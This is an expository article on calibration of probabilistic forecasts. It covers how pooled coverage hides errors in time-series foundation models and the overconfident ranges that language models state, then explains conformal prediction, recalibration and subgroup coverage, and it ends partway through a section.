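Few forecasts share exactly the same predicted quantile, so the researchers estimate the quantile-conditioned error from a fitted curve. They sort the forecasts at each horizon by predicted quantile and fit coverage with a curve that can rise or stay level as the quantile rises, but never fall. The fit groups neighbouring forecasts automatically, so nobody has to choose bins. The estimate can be too high because the curve also follows chance patterns, which gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive error. It can also be too low, because the curve misses any pattern in which coverage falls as the predicted quantile rises. For example,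 if a 50% quantile covered every outcome when it was low and none when it was high, the true error would be 50 points, but the estimate would be zero.

To measure the effect of chance, the researchers shuffled the records of hits and misses among the series in a dataset but left the predictions in place. This removed any link between coverage and predicted value. They recomputed the error on 999 shuffled datasets and compared the results with the original error.

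### Fourteen models on 55 datasets

The study tested 14 time-series foundation models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that includes energy, traffic, weather, sales and health series. Each configuration is a dataset at one sampling frequency. The table gives the errors in percentage points for six of the models.

| Model | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Quantile-conditioned |
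|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Moirai-Small | 5.3 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Mean of all 14 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

Horizon-wise error was about 40% larger than pooled error on average, and larger in 98% of model-dataset pairs. Moirai-Small has clearly lower pooled error than TimesFM-2.5 but slightly higher quantile-conditioned error. A buyer who chose between them on pooled error would be relying on a difference that largely disappears when the forecasts are split up.

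Some of the increase from column to column is noise, because coverage fluctuates more in small groups. In the shuffling test, chance accounted for about half of the increase from horizon-wise to quantile-conditioned error. The remaining half was statistically significant in 65% of the pairings, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A separate test found significant differences between horizons in 82% of the pairings. Noise made up about two thirds of the measured increase in datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows (one window is one complete forecast over all horizons), so these datasets were the least informative.

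Sundial had the worst coverage. Its nominal 80% interval contained only 40% of outcomes, so 60% fell outside it instead of the expected 20%. The model takes its quantiles from a sample of generated futures, but the sample size does not seem to explain the poor coverage, since increasing it from 100 to 500 changed the model's errors by at most 0.2 points. At the 1% level, its coverage error averaged about 15 points, which means that roughly 16% of outcomes fell below a value that only 1% should have fallen below.

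Sundial's intervals are too narrow almost everywhere, so a single pooled count is enough to detect the problem. Miscalibration is harder to detect in a model whose intervals are too narrow in some cases and too wide in others, because the errors offset each other in the pooled count.

### Errors that cancel

In two cases from the study, errors in high and low forecasts offset each other. Moirai-Small predicted hourly air pollution with a pooled error of 1.5 points, and Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic speeds at five-minute intervals with a pooled error of 3.1 points. The study then divided the forecasts at each horizon into fifths by predicted quantile. If the forecasts are calibrated within each fifth, every percentage in the table should be 10%.

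| Forecasts | Miss counted | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Outcome below the 10% quantile | 2% | 26% |
| Traffic speed | Outcome above the 90% quantile | 29% | 4% |

When Moirai-Small predicted a pollution peak, pollution fell below the forecast's lower limit at more than twice the nominal rate. Traffic speed exceeded the upper limit at almost three times the nominal rate when Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion. Both models made forecasts that were too extreme, with high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, so the errors in these two cases had opposite signs.

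With this pattern, a warehouse would have its excess shortages on days with low forecasts, when demand exceeds the model's upper limit too often. On busy days the upper limits would be too high, so a manager who inspected only the busiest days would not notice the shortages.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* lists seven examples, including electricity use and spare-parts demand, and all of them show the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it seems, because the researchers picked examples with significant gaps and their estimator detects only coverage that rises with the predicted quantile, as happens when forecasts are too extreme. Models whose forecasts are not extreme enough at either end could be equally common and would not be detected.

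The spare-parts example is also harder to interpret because 79% of its outcomes are zero. If a model correctly predicts that solar output at midnight will be zero, all its quantiles are zero and all of them cover the outcome. Its 10% quantile then has 100% coverage and an apparent error of 90 points, although the forecast is perfect. Products that often sell nothing cause the same problem. Leaving out the datasets where more than 5% of outcomes shared a single value reduced the average gap between quantile-conditioned and horizon-wise error only from 3.5 to 3.3 points, so this effect does not explain the main result. Audits of rare-sales forecasts should still handle the zeros separately.

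Errors can also cancel between hours of the day. On hourly traffic speeds, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but its horizon-wise error was 9.8 points, and the error reached 38 points at some of the 48 horizons. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, so someone who always used the forecast for the morning rush hour would have seen the same large error every day. Making the same correction at every horizon cannot fix this, because it raises or lowers coverage at all hours together.

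Longer forecasts make cancellation worse. On the 21 configurations with short, medium and long tasks, the average pooled error rose from 5.6 points for forecasts of about 49 steps to 9.7 points for forecasts of about 737, while the error at the worst horizon rose from 13 to almost 30 points.

### Why an earlier study called these models well calibrated

In 2025, Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets and reached a much more favourable conclusion, that such models are generally well calibrated, with no consistent tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Pooled errors were close to or below 5 points on five of the datasets. On the sixth, monthly counts of US patents, the errors ran from 15 to 26 points and every model was overconfident.

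The two studies found similar pooled errors. TiRex averages 5.6 points over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues and 5.0 over the 55 configurations of the later study, while Chronos-Bolt averages 5.8 and 5.1. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the models did not get worse between the studies. In the later study, separating the horizons raised TiRex's measured error to 8.0 points, and then separating the predicted values raised it to 11.6.

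Pooling explains only part of the disagreement. Adler and colleagues judged the models partly by comparing them with two older methods, ARIMA and a neural network called N-BEATS, fitted to each dataset. ARIMA's pooled error ranged from 13 to 25 points and N-BEATS's from 6 to 24, so a foundation model with an error of 5 points is a clear improvement. A user who needs a 90% limit to hold 90% of the time has a stricter standard. The results also differ because the studies tested different models. All five models in the earlier study predict quantiles directly, and that study did not include Sundial or Chronos-T5, which had the largest pooled errors in the later one.

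Adler and colleagues found that calibration worsened as the models predicted further ahead, but on online reviews, store sales and crime reports the error stayed close to or below 5 points even 64 steps out. Pooling over horizons therefore seems to have hidden little on those datasets. However, their test design may have hidden errors tied to the time of day. They moved the starting point of each forecast forward by one, four or eight steps at a time, so on hourly data the forecasts for a given horizon fell at several different times of day. An error tied to the morning rush hour, for example, would be spread across many horizons and partly cancel within each. An evaluator who suspects such an error should group the forecasts by hour as well as by horizon.

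### Coverage published with new models

Developers of forecasting models usually compete on accuracy, but some now also publish coverage. Meyer and colleagues measured coverage for t0-alpha, the smaller of the two models they released in September 2026, on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. Its nominal 80% interval covered 78.4% of outcomes, and its nominal 50% interval covered 47.8%. Pooled coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of nominal at all eleven quantile levels they checked, and exactly half the outcomes fell below the predicted median.

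Pooling over forecast steps gives more influence to datasets with many steps. A second calculation gave each dataset equal weight, and coverage then fell below nominal at every level from 20% upwards, by between 0.4 and 2.5 points. The quantiles were too low on the small datasets, which the large ones had outweighed in the pooled figures. The differences are modest, but the equal-weight figure is more useful to a company whose data resemble one of the small datasets.

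The extreme quantiles had a larger problem because the model predicts quantiles only between 10% and 90%, and the released software returns the nearest available quantile when a user requests a more extreme one. A user who requests the 99% quantile receives the 90% quantile, which covered 89.3% of outcomes, so the miss rate is almost 11 times the one requested. The safety guarantee would not hold for a robot whose path planner requests 99.75% circles to keep a whole trip safe. Meyer and colleagues also tested a formula that extends the tails beyond the model's own quantiles, which raised coverage at the 99% level to 98.4%.

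They ran three other public models on a subset of 12 tasks.

| Model | Coverage of 1% quantile | Coverage of 99% quantile | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 9.1% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto | 1.3% | 97.6% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 98.4% | 74.4% |

The model with the best 80% interval has the worst 99% quantile, and Chronos-2 shows the reverse pattern. Chronos-2 was trained on 21 quantile levels, including 1% and 99%, so it learned its extreme quantiles from data, while TiRex's software has the same cut-off as t0-alpha's. No single number is therefore enough to choose a model. Chronos-2 and Toto are better for planning around a 99% limit, and t0-alpha and TiRex are better for users of the 80% interval.

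A model can also forecast accurately and have very poor coverage. *MORPHEUS-2.0* (Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues, 2026) describes two forecasters released in October. The smaller one's median forecasts were more accurate on GIFT-Eval than those of Chronos-2, a larger model, but its nominal 80% intervals covered only 49.3% of outcomes. Its score on the whole forecast distribution was worse than Chronos-2's, which suggests poor coverage but doesn't measure the shortfall.

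The larger version combines five such models. A small network sets each model's weight from the recent data and the requested horizon, and the system uses these weights to mix the models' predicted distributions. Where the five disagree, the mixture is wider than a typical model's distribution. This raised coverage of the 80% intervals to 75.7%, which is still too low, even though the combined system had the best accuracy of any published system on the benchmark for both the median and the full distribution.

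### Ranges stated by language models

Forecasting models normally output quantiles, but a language model has to write a range in words when asked for one. These ranges have been consistently overconfident.

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, a benchmark of Fermi questions from Science Olympiad competitions. They kept 500 questions for testing and asked models for ranges whose ends were whole powers of ten, at stated confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The main models were small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that have long been out of date. Averaged across these models, the nominal 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

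For all the main models, as for GPT-4o mini, coverage hardly changed when the researchers asked for more confidence. The use of whole powers of ten cannot explain the shortfall, because a range that has to include 90% of the probability in such coarse steps will usually include more than 90%, which should produce overcoverage. The prompt also asked the models to keep the response under 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left little room for reasoning.

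QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, tests larger models on a more practical task. Its 1,000 questions ask for quantities in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could not look them up, because their training data ended before September 2025 and the archive they could search held about 320,000 articles from January to August of that year.

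Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at a nominal 90%, with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. Ranges with a nominal coverage of 90% should miss 10% of the time, but the best model's missed about twice that often and the worst model's almost four times as often. Newer generations generally did better than older ones from the same company, so their successors may do better still.

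When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of these models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the ranges widened with each level, but by too little, and the shortfall grew with the level. Coverage was also higher when the prompt named a level. GPT-5.4's ranges covered 75.3% of answers when the prompt asked for 90% confidence and 68.2% when it named no level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 73.6% and 67.0%. A user who asks only for "a range" should expect a narrower one than a user who asks for a 90% range.

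More reasoning had a mixed effect. In this experiment the models received background information but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Even with all 1,000 questions, the margin of error on one of these figures is almost 3 points. Chance could explain GPT-5.1's rises and falls, but Claude Opus 4.5's gain is too large for that. Even at high effort, every model remained well short of 90%.

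### Large quantities and hard questions

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models struggle to produce ranges on the right scale for very large numbers.

That conclusion needs some caution, because it comes from grouping the questions by their true answers. Even a perfect forecaster has poor coverage among unusually large outcomes, since that group contains a disproportionate share of the outcomes that landed above their intervals. For example, the ideal forecaster from the earlier simulation sees μ each day and gives the correct 90% interval, from μ − 1.645 to μ + 1.645. Its intervals cover 98% of outcomes close to 0 but only 58% of outcomes close to 3.

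Quantile-conditioned coverage avoids this selection effect because it sorts cases by the prediction, which is made before the outcome occurs. In QuantSightBench, the answers run from below 1 to above 100,000, and the differences between them are probably much larger than the width of a typical predicted range, so the selection effect likely explains only part of the drop in coverage. Sorting the questions by the model's median prediction would show how much of the drop it explains.

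The number of searches gives a sounder comparison, since it too is fixed before the answer is known. Over all models, ranges covered about 86% of the answers when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. The researchers attribute this drop to models searching more when a question is harder. A well-calibrated model would make its ranges wide enough on hard questions to keep covering 90% of the answers. These models widened their ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not enough. Pooling easy and hard questions therefore understates coverage on the easy ones and overstates it on the hard ones, where the range matters most.

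Access to information accounts for some of the difference between models. The open-weight models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 gained the most from search. Stronger models gained less, and GPT-5.1's ranges contained the correct answer slightly less often with search (74.6%) than with background information alone. Missing facts therefore can't fully explain overconfidence. A model that lacks facts can still be calibrated if it gives a wide range.

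### Explanations for the narrow ranges

Epstein and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it had tunnel vision. In their theory, the model's knowledge implies a full distribution over possible answers, but the model answers each query from only a slice of it. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between queries. The model then reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the whole distribution.

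The theory predicts the flat coverage. A range that contains 1 − α of the slice contains only β · (1 − α) of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, coverage cannot exceed 65% at any nominal level. The ranges would cover 59%, 62% and 64% of outcomes at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, which is close to GPT-4o mini's 63%, 59% and 64%.

This agreement only weakly supports the theory, because the researchers devised it to explain the flat curve, and other causes would produce one too. A model that gave the same range whatever percentage appeared in the prompt would have equally flat coverage. The theory makes a more distinctive prediction that, because the slice moves, the ends of the range should vary when the same question is repeated, and their spread should reveal the full distribution. For a 90% range, taking the 5% quantile of many lower ends and the 95% quantile of many upper ends should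 restore correct coverage. Testing this could distinguish tunnel vision from a failure to use the percentage.

The same paper also suggests that once a model has written one line of argument, its answer depends on that argument and ignores others it might have written. Its range then reflects the uncertainty that remains under one set of assumptions instead of the uncertainty across all of them. On a simple reading, more reasoning should therefore make overconfidence worse. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest the opposite, although longer reasoning may also let a model consider several sets of assumptions.

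Adler and colleagues' explanation is that the forecasting models they studied were trained on the pinball loss, which penalises a quantile with the wrong coverage, whereas developers train text and image models to reduce reconstruction or classification errors. Evidence from forecasting models only partly supports this, because the pinball loss is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for good coverage. The smaller Morpheus-2.0 model was also trained on it, but its 80% intervals covered less than half of the outcomes. The Moirai models were trained on a different loss, the likelihood of the observed values, and had some of the lowest pooled errors of the 14 models.

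For language models, the training explanation fits best with GPT-4o mini's results, since ranges built from its answer probabilities had much better coverage than the ranges it stated. Ordinary training rewards accurate next-token probabilities but doesn't check whether a range stated in an answer contains the true value. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest adding that check by using the interval score as a reward in further training. If the missing feedback is the main reason stated ranges have worse coverage, models trained this way should state wider ranges on hard questions without widening their ranges on easy ones.

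## The conformal guarantee and other ways to correct coverage

Developers can retrain a model with a reward for accurate ranges. Most users can't, but they can correct the ranges if they have a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Correcting ranges after training is called recalibration. Conformal prediction is a form of recalibration with a proven guarantee. Under one assumption about the data, the corrected intervals have at least the stated coverage on average, however bad the model is. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the earliest version in 1998. Most practical work now uses split conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set of past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training.

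### Correcting a pair of quantiles

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied the split method to quantile forecasts. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the natural starting point is the model's 5% quantile, l, and its 95% quantile, u. The correction takes four steps:

1. For each of the n past cases, compute the score max(l − y, y − u), where y is the outcome.
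2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply (1 − α) by (n + 1), round up to a whole number k, and take the kth smallest score. Call it c.
4. For each new case, report the interval from l − c to u + c.

The score measures how far the outcome lies from the nearer end of the interval. It is positive outside the interval and negative inside.

Suppose the warehouse has kept 19 days out of training. On one of them the model's interval ran from 70 to 140 and demand was 148. The score is the larger of 70 − 148 and 148 − 140, which is 8. On another day the interval was the same but demand was 133, so the score is −7. In order, the 19 scores are

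−31, −28, −26, −22, −21, −17, −15, −14, −12, −9, −7, −6, −4, −2, 1, 4, 8, 12, 19

Five scores are positive, so the model's nominal 90% intervals missed on five of the 19 days and covered only 74%. The rank k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 12, so c = 12. The warehouse lowers every future 5% quantile by 12 units and raises every 95% quantile by 12. If tomorrow's forecast runs from 75 to 150, the corrected interval runs from 63 to 162. When a model's intervals are too wide, c is negative and the same steps narrow them.

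The rank k cannot exceed the number of past cases. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine past cases, a 99% interval needs 99, and the robot's 99.75% circles around pedestrians need 399. With fewer cases, the method returns an infinite interval, which keeps the guarantee but is useless.

Romano and colleagues tested the correction on eleven public datasets, splitting each at random 20 times and aiming for 90% coverage. The widths below are in units of each dataset's average outcome.

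| Intervals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network quantiles, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Neural network quantiles, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Random forest quantiles, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Random forest quantiles, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| Neural network point forecast with a fixed conformal margin | 89.9% | 2.16 |

The correction doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because the researchers also tuned the levels of the starting quantiles. The last row has the same guarantee as the corrected quantiles, but its intervals are about 50% wider because a fixed margin cannot shrink on easy cases. With coverage guaranteed, the width of the intervals depends on the quality of the underlying model.

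A single correction for both ends controls only their combined miss rate, so most of the misses can still fall on one side. Romano and colleagues also correct each end using its own scores, l − y for the lower and y − u for the upper, and allow half the total miss rate at each. This guarantees each quantile's coverage separately, but it widened the neural network's intervals from an average of 1.40 to 1.58. A warehouse manager who worries only about running out of stock can correct the upper quantile alone.

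### The rank argument

The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the 19 past scores and tomorrow's score are all different, then under exchangeability every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. Tomorrow's score therefore has probability 1/20 of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

Tomorrow's demand y falls inside the corrected interval if l − c ≤ y ≤ u + c, which is the same as max(l − y, y − u) ≤ c. The interval therefore covers the outcome exactly when tomorrow's score is no larger than c, the 18th smallest past score. In that case, at most 17 past scores are below tomorrow's, so its rank among the 20 is at most 18. Otherwise, at least 18 past scores are below it, so its rank is 19 or 20. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

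For any n, the same steps give coverage of k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because k was rounded up, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). The rule multiplies by n + 1 instead of n because, with 100 past cases and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, while the 91st gives 90.1%. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. Romano and colleagues found that their corrected random forests covered too much on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where many scores were equal.

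Exchangeability enters at one point, the claim that all ranks are equally likely. Nothing in the proof depends on the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the model. But some ordinary practices make the ranks unequal:

- If the model had trained on the 19 calibration days, it would fit them too closely, and their scores would tend to be smaller than tomorrow's.
- If the warehouse compares two models on the calibration days and keeps the more accurate one, it favours a model that happened to do well on those days. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* asks readers to explain why this choice voids the guarantee.
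- If demand is growing, tomorrow's score tends to be larger than the past ones, although other conformal methods can adjust for changing data.

### Coverage with one fixed calibration set

The guaranteed 90% is a probability over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. If many warehouses each computed a correction from their own 19 calibration days, on average 90% of them would cover their next day's demand. But a single warehouse may use the same correction for years. If its 19 days happened to be easy to predict, the correction, c, is too small, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the warehouse uses it.

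*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the distribution of this long-run coverage when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. For each past score, some share of all possible future scores falls at or below it. These n shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the corrected interval is the kth smallest of them, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

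| Past cases | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.01% |

A larger calibration set hardly changes the average coverage, but it makes a large shortfall much less likely. The chance of a small shortfall stays close to one half, because the distribution of coverage is centred near the target.

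A stricter guarantee removes most of that risk. The provider picks a higher rank, so that coverage is at least 90% for, say, 95% of the calibration sets it might have drawn. This guarantee is usually more relevant to a buyer, who gets one system with one calibration set. With 100 past cases, the provider uses the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage to 95%. With 1,000 cases, it uses the 916th instead of the 901st, and average coverage rises only to 91.5%. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score is too small to meet the guarantee.

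Both the Beta distribution and the stricter guarantee require independent cases, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Demand on neighbouring days tends to be similar, so 1,000 consecutive days contain less information than 1,000 independent cases, and the true spread is probably wider than the table shows.

### Relabelling the quantiles

A user can also keep the model's quantiles and change their labels. If the model's 95% quantile covered 90% of past outcomes, the user can report it as the 90% quantile. Isotonic regression does this for all levels at once. It fits a non-decreasing curve to the past coverage at each level, which keeps the quantiles in order.

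The conformal correction above moves every interval's limits by the same number of units. Relabelling moves them further on days when the model is less certain, because its quantiles are then further apart. However, relabelling cannot produce a limit beyond the model's most extreme quantile, so if the highest quantile covers 89% of outcomes, it cannot provide a 99% limit.

A curve fitted to a small calibration set doesn't guarantee coverage by itself, but the rank argument can. In *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, Zou, Zhu and Nan (2026) record the level at which each past outcome fell within its own forecast distribution, then choose the new levels by rank. Nineteen past levels divide the range from 0 to 100% into 20 gaps, and a new outcome's level is equally likely to land in any of them. Eighteen of the gaps lie between the smallest and largest past levels, so the new level has a 90%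 chance of landing between those two. If they are 2% and 99%, the 90% interval runs from the model's 2% quantile to its 99% quantile.

The rule printed in the paper is off by one rank. For 19 cases, it uses the second smallest level as the lower limit, which leaves 17 of the 20 gaps between the limits and gives only 85% coverage. The error shrinks as the calibration set grows. In the paper's own simulation with 200 calibration cases, coverage was between 89.1% and 89.6% against a target of 90%.

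*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also measures how much relabelling helps. The researchers fitted the curve to the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and tested it on the later ones, using the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 windows. Isotonic regression had these average effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pooled error | −37% |
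| Horizon-wise error | −19% |
| Quantile-conditioned error | −15% |
| Gap between horizon-wise and pooled error | +24% |

The improvement was smaller on stricter measures. Relabelling helped most where a model's coverage was wrong in much the same way everywhere. It cut pooled error by between 51% and 62% for Sundial, TimesFM-2.5 and the two Chronos-T5 models, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. But horizon-wise error fell in only 62% of the model-dataset pairs, so a user should check the result before adopting it.

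Relabelling barely changed the errors that depend on the predicted value. In the earlier air pollution and traffic examples, low and high forecasts had opposite errors. Relabelling applies one curve to all forecasts, so it shifts the low and high ones together. The extra error found by sorting forecasts by predicted value fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 points for pollution and from 4.0 to 3.8 for traffic.

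When the researchers drew the calibration windows at random from the whole period, pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. A random draw makes the calibration and test windows close to exchangeable. A deployed system can learn only from past outcomes, so the 37% reduction is the realistic one.

### Errors that differ by horizon

The same study proves that no single relabelling can remove errors that differ by horizon, such as those in the earlier warehouse example. The 90% quantile there covered 96% of outcomes for the next day and 84% for a week ahead, so the horizon-wise error was 6 points larger than the pooled error.

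A single relabelling replaces the model's 90% quantile with another of its quantiles, using the same one at both horizons. Choosing a higher quantile cannot lower coverage, so next-day coverage stays at least 6 points too high, while choosing a lower one cannot raise it, so week-ahead coverage stays at least 6 points too low. Either way, one horizon keeps an error of at least 6 points, so the average error over the two is at least 3 points, which is half the gap.

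The general proof works the same way. Each level has two sums, the total overcoverage across horizons with too much coverage and the total undercoverage across horizons with too little. The gap at that level is twice the smaller sum, divided by the number of horizons. Any single relabelling leaves at least one sum no smaller than before, so the horizon-wise error cannot fall below half the original gap. The argument also applies to a conformal correction that adds the same c at every horizon, because a larger c cannot lower coverage anywhere. The remedy is to calibrate each horizon separately, but this leaves fewer past cases for each correction.

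Relabelling can increase the measured quantile-conditioned error. In an artificial case from the study, removing a small pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error to 50 points. The model predicts the same median for two kinds of day, but all outcomes fall below it on one kind and almost none on the other. Sorting by the predicted median cannot separate the two kinds, so the measured error is small. After relabelling, the predictions differ between the two kinds, and the measured error rises. Most of the failure therefore existed before the correction, and the low quantile-conditioned error beforehand did not show that the forecasts were good.

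### Repairing the ranges of language models

The conformal steps work with any source of ranges, including a language model that states them in words. Epstein and colleagues applied the steps to FermiEval, the benchmark of order-of-magnitude questions on which nominal 99% ranges covered about 65% of the answers. They computed Romano and colleagues' score on held-out questions and used it to widen the ranges for the 500 test questions, which raised coverage to about 99%.

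The interval score also improved. At the 99% level, it fell by 54% for GPT-4o mini, from 238 to 109, and by an average of 59% across three models. At the 90% level, the average drop was 25%. Ranges built from GPT-4o mini's answer probabilities needed no calibration questions, but they scored 191 at the 99% level and have no coverage guarantee.

A score of 109 is still poor. FermiEval measures answers in powers of ten, and at the 99% level the score is the average width of the ranges plus 200 times the average distance by which answers fall outside them. If only 1% of answers fall outside, a score that high means the ranges span tens of powers of ten, the few misses are enormous, or both. The correction also widens every range by the same number of powers of ten, whether the question is easy or hard. This makes the stated 99% accurate on average, but the widths are no better at distinguishing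 questions the model can answer well from those it can't. The guarantee applies only to questions exchangeable with the calibration set, so a correction learned on Science Olympiad questions comes with no guarantee for a company's sales estimates.

### False trust in an average

A common objection is that people will read "guaranteed 90% coverage" as a promise about their own case. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) says the method's simplicity hides an important drawback, which is that coverage is right on average but not necessarily for each individual. Even the trivial forecaster described earlier satisfies the guarantee. Zou and colleagues warn that an average guarantee may be insufficient in high-stakes uses. A hospital that sees the word "guaranteed" might check a model less carefully than an uncorrected one, leaving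 patients in a badly covered group worse off.

The guarantee still sets a minimum for overall coverage. Where exchangeability holds and the calibration set is reasonably large, a shortfall like that of the 99% ranges that covered 65% is very unlikely. The guarantee also limits the miss rate for large groups. If the overall miss rate is 10%, a group that makes up half of all cases can have a miss rate of at most 20%. The limit is weaker for small groups, and the ranges could miss every case in a group that makes up a tenth of the total.

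Further checks can then look for cases where coverage differs from the average. Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from a test case's features whether it was covered or missed, and evaluate the classifier on cases not used in training. If coverage is 90% whatever the features, no classifier can do better on average than a constant forecast of 90%. If one does better, its advantage gives a lower bound on the average gap between conditional coverage and the target. In one of their simulations, the estimated bound for a standard conformal method was 7.6 points. A classifier that does no better than the constant forecast is weaker evidence, because another classifier or more data might still reveal a pattern.

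The objection is a good reason to change how providers word their claims, but it doesn't justify leaving intervals uncorrected, because uncorrected intervals have no guarantee for groups either. A provider could state which cases and dates the calibration set covers, how many cases it contains, and whether the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets or holds with 95% confidence for the set in use.

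## How subgroups are missed when the average is right

Suppose a warehouse forecasts demand for 900 established products and 100 new ones, with a nominal 90% interval for each. The intervals contain the outcome for 828 of the established products (92%) and 72 of the new ones (72%). Overall coverage is therefore exactly 90%, and the published coverage error is zero. But for the manager who stocks the new products, the intervals miss 28% of outcomes, almost three times the stated 10%.

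The errors cancel because there are nine times as many established products as new ones, so each percentage point of overcoverage among the established products offsets nine points of undercoverage among the new ones. A large group whose coverage looks almost right can therefore hide a serious shortfall in a small one.

### How low a group's coverage can fall

Let π be a group's share of all cases and m its miss rate. The group's misses then make up a share π · m of all cases, which cannot exceed the overall miss rate, α:

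π · m ≤ α, so m ≤ α/π

The table gives the lowest coverage a group can have when overall coverage is exactly as stated.

| Group's share of cases | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Where the table shows 0%, the intervals could miss every member of the group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those patients make up at most 5% of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else.

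Tightening the overall level can protect every group of a given size. By the same inequality, to guarantee 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the overall miss rate must be at most 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Everyone then gets a 99.5% interval, which is usually far too wide to be useful.

The worst case requires every miss to fall in one group, and real errors are usually spread more evenly. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), a paper about a software library, describes an early example from a 2005 textbook by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. Their conformal classifier for handwritten digits had an overall error rate of almost exactly 5%, as intended, but the rate was 11.7% on the digit 5 and below 1% on the digit 0.

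### Calibrating each group separately

An obvious remedy is to correct each group separately. Researchers call this Mondrian calibration, and *Conformal Prediction* (2020) traces the name to the painter Piet Mondrian. The method divides cases into categories much as his best-known pictures divide the canvas into rectangles.

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to quantile forecasts. It follows the conformal steps described earlier, but takes the scores only from past cases in the new case's group. The warehouse would compute one correction from past forecasts for new products and another from past forecasts for established ones. The rank argument then holds within each group, so coverage in the group is at least 1 − α if its past and new cases are exchangeable. The underlying model can still learn from all groups' data, because only the correction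 has to come from the group.

A group that the model predicts badly gets wider intervals. Romano, Barber and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the extra width shows users how uncertain the model's predictions are for that group and gives the provider a reason to collect more data on it.

### Larger errors and too few past cases

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) traced undercoverage in groups of Alzheimer's patients to two mechanisms. One affects intervals with a correction shared by the whole population, and the other affects intervals calibrated on the group alone.

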